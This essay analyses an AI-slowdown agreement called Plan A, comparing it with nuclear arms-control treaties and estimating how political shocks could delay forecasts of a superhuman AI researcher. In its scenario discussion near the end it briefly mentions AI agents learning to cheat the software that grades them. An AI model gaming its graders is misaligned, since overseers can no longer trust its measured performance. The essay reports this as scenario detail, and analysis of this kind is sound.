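*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay published on LessWrong, argues that Plan A is only half of a deal. The plan explains how governments would observe each other's research and how they could destroy each other's data centres, but it has no procedure for deciding which research to ban. In the scenario, that decision depends on what most nations think, weighted by their bargaining power. The essay asks whether this would lead to regular confrontations like the Cuban missile crisis.

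In Kokotajlo's example of such a dispute, a Chinese company tries out a method that lets AIs learn on the job. The Chinese regulator considers the method safe, but American officials don't. Unless they are frightened enough to destroy China's data centres, they can respond only with tariffs, export controls or diplomatic pressure.

A change of leader would make the lack of a procedure more serious. In the essay's discussion, its author suggests that China might refuse to sign because an unstable American president could order the destruction for some unrelated reason. A country that depended less on AI might also start the destruction deliberately, expecting its rival to lose more. The warning of a dangerous AI project might be a dispute among experts, which is less clear than a nuclear launch detected by radar.

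The threat of destruction could also be too weak. Suppose the United States would lose 20 units if it destroyed China's data centres, because China would destroy America's in return, and 100 units if a Chinese project went wrong. Carrying out the threat makes sense if the chance of that disaster is above 20%. After several years of rapid growth, the loss from destroying the data centres might be 60 units, and the United States would tolerate any risk below 60%. The growing loss that discourages governments from leaving the agreement would then also protect a government that broke it.

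Kokotajlo accepts that something like this could happen. He imagines a new, strongly pro-AI American president whose companies say they have made superintelligence safe. Other governments doubt this, but not enough to wreck their own economies over it, so the United States goes ahead. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because it would follow several years of slower and more public research.

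A member of the team behind the plan made a similar argument in reply to the essay. The team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but it believes that public research and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. The same member conceded that the case for China wanting a deal is much weaker if China catches up by itself or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The reply only partly answers the objection, because an arrangement that is better than an unrestrained race can still be too dangerous for a cautious government to sign.

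The essay also describes a less dramatic way the agreement could go wrong. To protect privacy, the plan forbids companies to store some people's conversations with AI. A later government could drop that rule but keep the monitoring, and no other country would destroy a data centre in response.

### One president and two nuclear treaties

Nuclear diplomacy suggests how long such an agreement might take. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed, and the first treaty limiting the superpowers' missile defences came 26 years later. *Plan A by AI 2040*, another LessWrong post, argues that the case against an AI deal is no stronger than the case against a nuclear deal was in the late 1940s, but describes the long delay as worrying.

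Once governments have signed, their agreements have had very different fates:

| Agreement | American participation | American approval | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Senate consent | President George W. Bush withdrew |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | President's decision | President Trump withdrew |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Senate consent | It reached the end of its term |

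The ABM Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither superpower could hope to attack and then block the retaliation. It survived five changes of American president and the end of the Soviet Union. An agreement with a constant 6.3% chance of failing each year would have only a 14% chance of lasting the 30 years that it did. George W. Bush withdrew because he wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea, not because Russia had cheated, and Russia was too weak to stop him.

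Under the Iran deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Barack Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and the relief depended partly on waivers that the president had to keep renewing. Donald Trump had campaigned against the deal and left it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within its limits. Iran waited about a year before exceeding those limits, but a country that waited that long in an AI race might already have lost.

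START I reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union broke up five months after Mikhail Gorbachev signed it, but Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet obligations, and the treaty ran for its full fifteen years. George W. Bush kept START I but left the ABM Treaty, though both were Senate-approved treaties with Russia. The ABM Treaty prevented him from building the missile defenses he wanted, while START I mostly limited weapons he was willing to give up, and its inspections gave him useful information about Russia's arsenal.

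Plan A looks more like the ABM Treaty, because it would stop a president from building what may be the most valuable technology in history. It would be more like START I if the president were also afraid of building it. A new leader's view of the danger could therefore matter more than the quality of the inspections, although three agreements are too few to establish a rule.

### Designing for the next leader

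Senate approval gives an agreement only limited protection, since Bush withdrew from a treaty that the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2. Domestic law is harder for one person to undo. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. If Congress put the limits into law, a president couldn't remove them just by leaving an agreement with Beijing. The president could still decline to enforce them, as the Trump administration did for 18 months with Biden's rule on chips, so courts or an independent regulator would need the power to step in.

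Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 the team suggested several domestic rules. One would make AI companies devote perhaps 70% of their computing power to outside customers. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Kokotajlo expects that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which copy so much American work. If he is right, the United States could keep such rules for some time even without China's cooperation.

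An agreement can also be designed so that a new president would gain less by breaking it. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the computing power that would build up under Plan A "dry tinder", and proposes limiting new data centres while letting algorithms improve. If the agreement broke down, companies would then need years to build data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but notes that algorithms cannot be uninvented, and that safer but less efficient kinds of AI may need the extra computing power. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger numbers of familiar ones.

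Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, outside arbitration and a notice period for withdrawal. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice. In the unrestrained race described in *AI 2040*, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, so a government that could start racing on the day it gave notice would be about halfway to superintelligence when the six months ended. The notice period would be useful only if inspectors stayed and the limits remained in force until the last day. Narrow obligations would give a new leader less reason to leave, as with START I, but they would also do less to slow AI down.

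Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave Beijing unable to find all of China's own chips, and so unable to prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal. Good records of where chips are would be valuable even if an agreement failed, because leaders who wanted to replace it could start from them. The United States and Russia similarly reused a simplified version of START I's inspections in its successor, which took effect fourteen months after START I expired.

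## How political shocks move a forecast date

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland and colleagues all now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A SAR is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

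Those five quoted words contain almost all of the forecast's political assumptions. Suppose the forecast amounts to a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and that any slowdown would push SAR past that date. If the chance of a slowdown is more than one in six, the overall chance of SAR by the end of 2027 falls below 50%, even though nothing about the technology has changed.

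### From chips and researchers to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI research as a loop. Researchers think of ideas and write code to test them on chips. Good ideas make training more efficient, so the same chips produce a more capable AI, and the company also keeps buying chips. The more capable AI then takes over more of the research.

The first milestone is an automated coder, which could replace all of a company's programmers. To reach SAR, the AI also needs "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. After that, AIs improve themselves without human help. In some runs of the model, superintelligence follows SAR within months, while in others progress stalls until the company has more chips. The team runs the model many times with different settings to get a range of dates.

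The first stage can be simplified to a short calculation. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

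The full model also used METR's "time horizon", the length of coding task that an AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take. METR is a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) complained that a single setting, for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. By August the AI Futures Project had added two other methods, based on programmers' speed and on revenue, and all three gave similar dates. The forecasters still disagreed widely about how late the automated coder might be:

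| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts were also conditional. They assumed that companies would go as fast as was technically feasible. The model allows for slower growth in chips, investment, hiring and energy, all of which governments can affect, but it has no setting for an election, a war or a new law. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median about a year and a half later, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. The late dates in the table therefore mostly reflect doubt about the technology, and a reader worried about politics has to account for political risk separately.

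### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

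Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs that matched the new figure, and the median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

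Keeping only the matching runs makes sense if the model is sound, but the model gave this result less than a 4% chance, which is also a reason to think the model is wrong somewhere. The team looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods are probably a better guide here than the February date.

METR's estimate is also imprecise. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure, and the new dates depend heavily on it.

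In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this report, explains why doubling the pace of capability progress would require researchers to speed up much more than twofold. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as methods, so if only methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers and chips for experiments, and if the two matter equally, researchers have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12 times in informal polls.

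Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, then changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that researchers can't have become that much faster. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In this model, making researchers seven times as fast has the same effect as multiplying R&D compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11, so Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its R&D compute to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times as fast.

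Tadepalli thinks extra chips for experiments (R&D compute) explain much of the difference. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not R&D compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so productivity and R&D compute would rise together. Tadepalli's follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

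Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from what would have been sensible, so he assumes the company acted rationally, as forecasters assume governments do. That assumption is mild for a company with plenty of money. The OpenAI survey is less convincing, since it concerns another company and asks people to imagine a trade they will never make. Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up in public benchmarks, although its internal models had seemed weaker, which is surprising if internal AI now determines which company leads.

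His other objection concerns what comes after SAR. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, but METR's evidence covers only AI research. It can't show whether an excellent AI researcher would quickly become excellent at everything else.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

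The dispute bears on how much politicians can change the date. If extra chips caused much of the acceleration, taking chips away would undo much of it. Tadepalli therefore thinks his result supports regulation that restricts R&D compute.

### What a political decision does to research

Greenblatt's equation can also give a rough estimate of how much a political shock would affect software progress at a leading American company, as the table shows. The table assumes that computing power would otherwise grow fourfold each year, the rate at which Anthropic's spending on it is growing. All the shocks except the last are hypothetical, and their effects are calculated, not measured.

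| Political change | Effect on software progress | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on chip exports to China | Little direct effect | None calculated |
| A 25% tariff on chips, with no increase in the budget | Slower | 10% |
| A tenth of research labour leaves the country | Slower | 6% |
| Power shortages stop computing power growing for a year | Slower | 3 months lost in that year |
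| A war over Taiwan stops it growing for two years | Slower | 10 months lost in two years |
| A ban on releases, with R&D's share of chips rising from 66% to 80% | Faster | 9% |
| The government merges three equal companies | Faster | 64% from pooling chips |
| An agreed cut in R&D's share of chips from 66% to 20% | Slower | 42% |

Export controls hardly change when an American company builds SAR, although they take up much of the political argument about AI. They mainly affect how far behind China is. Looser controls could slow the American leader a little, if Nvidia sold China chips that American companies wanted. The indirect effects could be larger, because a president who sees a rival close behind has more reason to refuse a slowdown.

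Changes in the supply of data centres and electricity affect American companies directly but slowly. If a company's computing power stopped growing tomorrow, it would still have all its current chips, and in this model it would lose only about a week of progress in the first three months. A local ban matters even less, since a company that can't build in New York can try Texas. Faster permits also take time to have an effect, so a data centre approved in 2027 doesn't help a company that reaches SAR that autumn.

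A trade war or a financial crisis could also delay AI development by making investors unwilling to fund more computing power. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At a growth rate of 4x per year, ending up with half the computing power it had planned would put Anthropic about six months behind schedule on this input.

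But AI companies increasingly earn their own money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. A company that can pay for chips out of sales depends less on investors' mood, though more on governments letting it sell.

Visa rules probably matter less each year. The labour in the equation includes work done by AIs, so if AIs did most of the research, losing a tenth of the human staff would remove much less than a tenth of the total. People who leave may also join a competitor abroad, which slows one country more than the world.

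Regulation meant to slow AI development can speed it up. A company that can't serve a delayed model to customers has spare chips, which it could give to its researchers. The table shows the effect of doing so. The company would lose revenue, so this wouldn't work as a long-term plan, but it might work for nine months.

A war over Taiwan would be the largest shock to the supply of chips, since Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The ten-month figure in the table is based on the assumption that existing data centres keep running and that nobody attacks them. A war might also lead the US government to merge the companies' projects and put every available chip into military AI. The largest project would then grow even as the supply of new chips fell, so for a year or so the war could bring SAR closer.

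The last row shows a deliberate slowdown of the kind the November forecast excludes. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log everything their chips do and publish the share of computing power used to improve capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They think determined cheating would defeat simple logging, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already breaks down how the company uses its computing power, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

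The 42% slowdown in the table is probably too low once AIs have taken over the research. Under the equation, a company with a tenth of the computing power makes progress 2.8 times slower, but Larsen estimates six times slower for that stage. One likely reason is that the AIs doing the research also run on chips, so a company that loses chips also loses researchers. On Larsen's ratio, the same cut from 66% to 20% would slow progress by about 60%.

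### Nine months against ten years

How much a date moves depends on how long politics has to interfere. Let *W* be the years of uninterrupted progress still needed. Suppose that shocks arrive at a rate of *h* per year of progress and that each stops work for *D* years. On average there will be *hW* shocks, so

expected delay = h × W × D

and the chance of at least one shock is 1 − e^(−hW). With one shock every four years of progress (*h* = 0.25) and stops that last a year (*D* = 1), the results are:

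| Progress remaining | Chance of any shock | Expected delay | Median delay | 90th percentile of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 17% | About 2 months | None | 1 year |
| 3 years | 53% | 9 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 years | 92% | 2.5 years | 2 years | 5 years |

Political volatility is therefore a weak objection to a forecast of SAR in nine months, but a strong one to a forecast for 2036 that leaves politics out. In the first row, work continues without interruption in 83% of cases, so the median doesn't move.

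A real forecast is also uncertain about *W*. Suppose the technical forecast gives SAR a 63% chance of arriving in the next year and the same chance in each later year if it hasn't arrived yet. The median is then 8.3 months away, and the date by which SAR has a 90% chance of arriving is 2.3 years away. Adding the same political shocks moves the median only to 9.4 months, but it moves the 90% date to 3 years. Someone who reads only the median would conclude that politics hardly matters and miss a delay of more than eight months that affects planning for a late arrival.

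The technical dispute over short and long forecasts also matters for politics because it bears on how long governments have to intervene. In September, before METR's report, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If Naam is right, companies will need far more chips and money for many years, and each year gives governments another chance to interrupt the supply. If Lifland and colleagues are right, most governments would have to act almost immediately to make any difference.

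The least certain number in the calculation is *h*. To count as a shock, an event has to stop all the leading companies at about the same time. The American government's reversals on chip sales and its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk don't count, because a competitor only weeks behind would soon reach the same point as a company that was held up. No such shock occurred in 2025 or 2026. But at 95% confidence, two years without a shock are compatible with any rate up to about 1.5 a year, so the record barely limits the estimate.

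A one-year stop may also cause less than a year's delay. If companies keep adding chips during the stop, they restart with four times as many. By Greenblatt's equation, they would then make software progress 1.9 times as fast as before, so nine months of remaining work would take just under five, and the net delay would be about eight months. Stockpiled chips cause a more severe version of this problem in Plan A.

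### Shocks that speed things up

Political shocks can also bring a date forward. A government frightened by a rival might merge companies, lend them money or lift restrictions on power plants. If such shocks occur at a rate *a* and each brings the date forward by *S* years, the expected change in the date is *W*(*hD* − *aS*). With *a* = 0.25 and *S* = 0.5, these shocks would cancel half the expected delay.

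That works for long forecasts, but a shock can't bring a milestone forward by more than the time left before it. Suppose a merger makes research 50% faster. If it happens halfway through the last nine months, the remaining 4.5 months of work take three, which saves six weeks. A pause that began on the same day could last for years. Close to the milestone, political surprises are therefore more likely to make a forecast too early than too late, even if shocks that speed up research are as common as shocks that slow it down.

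The rate of shocks probably won't stay constant either, because AI frightens more people as it becomes more capable. If the rate rises to one per year of progress during the final nine months, the chance of a stop is 53% and the median delay is a full year. With nine months left, the median delay stays at zero until the rate passes about 0.92 a year, then jumps to the full year.

There were many warnings in 2026. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its progress, and Cotra thinks it already has. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Scripps News reported the finding about Anthropic's speed to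 a general audience the same day, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

So far these alarms have led to statements, measurements and one brief pause at OpenAI. A forecaster who raises *h* because people are frightened should also ask whether the resulting stops would last a year. If *h* = 1 but each stop lasts five weeks, the expected delay over nine months is less than four weeks.

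Governments also need time to act on an alarm. If a pause took about six months to put in place, like the American rule on rented computing power, only an alarm in the first three of the nine months could stop work before SAR. At a rate of one alarm a year, the chance of that is 22%, compared with 53% for an alarm at any point in the nine months. The delay might matter less if the alarm that eventually prompts the White House to act has already happened.

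Alarm can also push governments the other way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats METR's report as a reason to stop the companies. An official who believes that China can copy an American breakthrough might see it as a reason to finish first. The same event would then add to *h* in one country and to *a* in another, and a calculation that treats shocks as independent would miss this.

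### Several stories instead of one date

Some organisations represent political uncertainty with contrasting scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations organises its five scenarios by whether automated research makes progress fast or progress levels off, and by whether one actor dominates or several compete.

In the "Plateau" scenario, a renewed trade war between the United States and China raises the cost of American data centres. A recession looms, and investors lose interest. The largest models keep growing until mid-2026 because companies paid for the data centres before the downturn. The scenario is a good description of the lag between a political shock and its effect on research, which a single median date would not show.

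The scenario is less useful for judging how much the politics matters. Its AI also runs short of good training data, and its agents learn to cheat the software that grades them, so a reader can't tell how much of the stall in progress was due to the trade war. The technical part has also dated badly, since by 2026 AI companies were attracting heavy investment and their revenue was growing faster than ever. To isolate the effect of the politics, the Centre would need two scenarios with the same technology, one with a trade war and one without.

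Its two endings come closer to this, though they differ in how the technology turns out. In one, a final enormous training run disappoints and an AI winter follows. In the other, the run succeeds, someone strips the safeguards from a freely available model, and a wave of hacking follows. The governments of the United States, China and the European Union then hastily ban the open publication of large models. As in the calculation above, this shock becomes likely only because AI has alarmed people, and even then the ban does not restrict research.

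Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, reports that the British Government Office for Science's scenarios are meant to help officials make policy "more robust". Officials can ask whether a plan would still work in each scenario without first agreeing on a date. Mowshowitz recommends a similar test with two cases. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

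Without probabilities, though, readers can't use a set of scenarios to decide how much to spend on each. Suppose preparing for SAR in 2027 costs £1 billion and prevents £10 billion of damage if SAR arrives then. The preparation is worth the money if the chance of that is above 10%, but readers can't tell whether it is from five equally prominent scenarios. They may also assume that each scenario has a 20% chance, which nobody intended.

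The AI Futures Project has estimated probabilities for a few political outcomes. Its forecasters gave a race at nearly full speed a 25–50% chance, yet their headline date assumes no substantial slowdown. That probability can't simply be used to discount the date, because some of the other outcomes might begin after 2027 or slow research only slightly. A forecast that gave separate dates and probabilities for a full-speed race, a short pause and a lasting agreement would let readers change the political assumptions without rebuilding the model.
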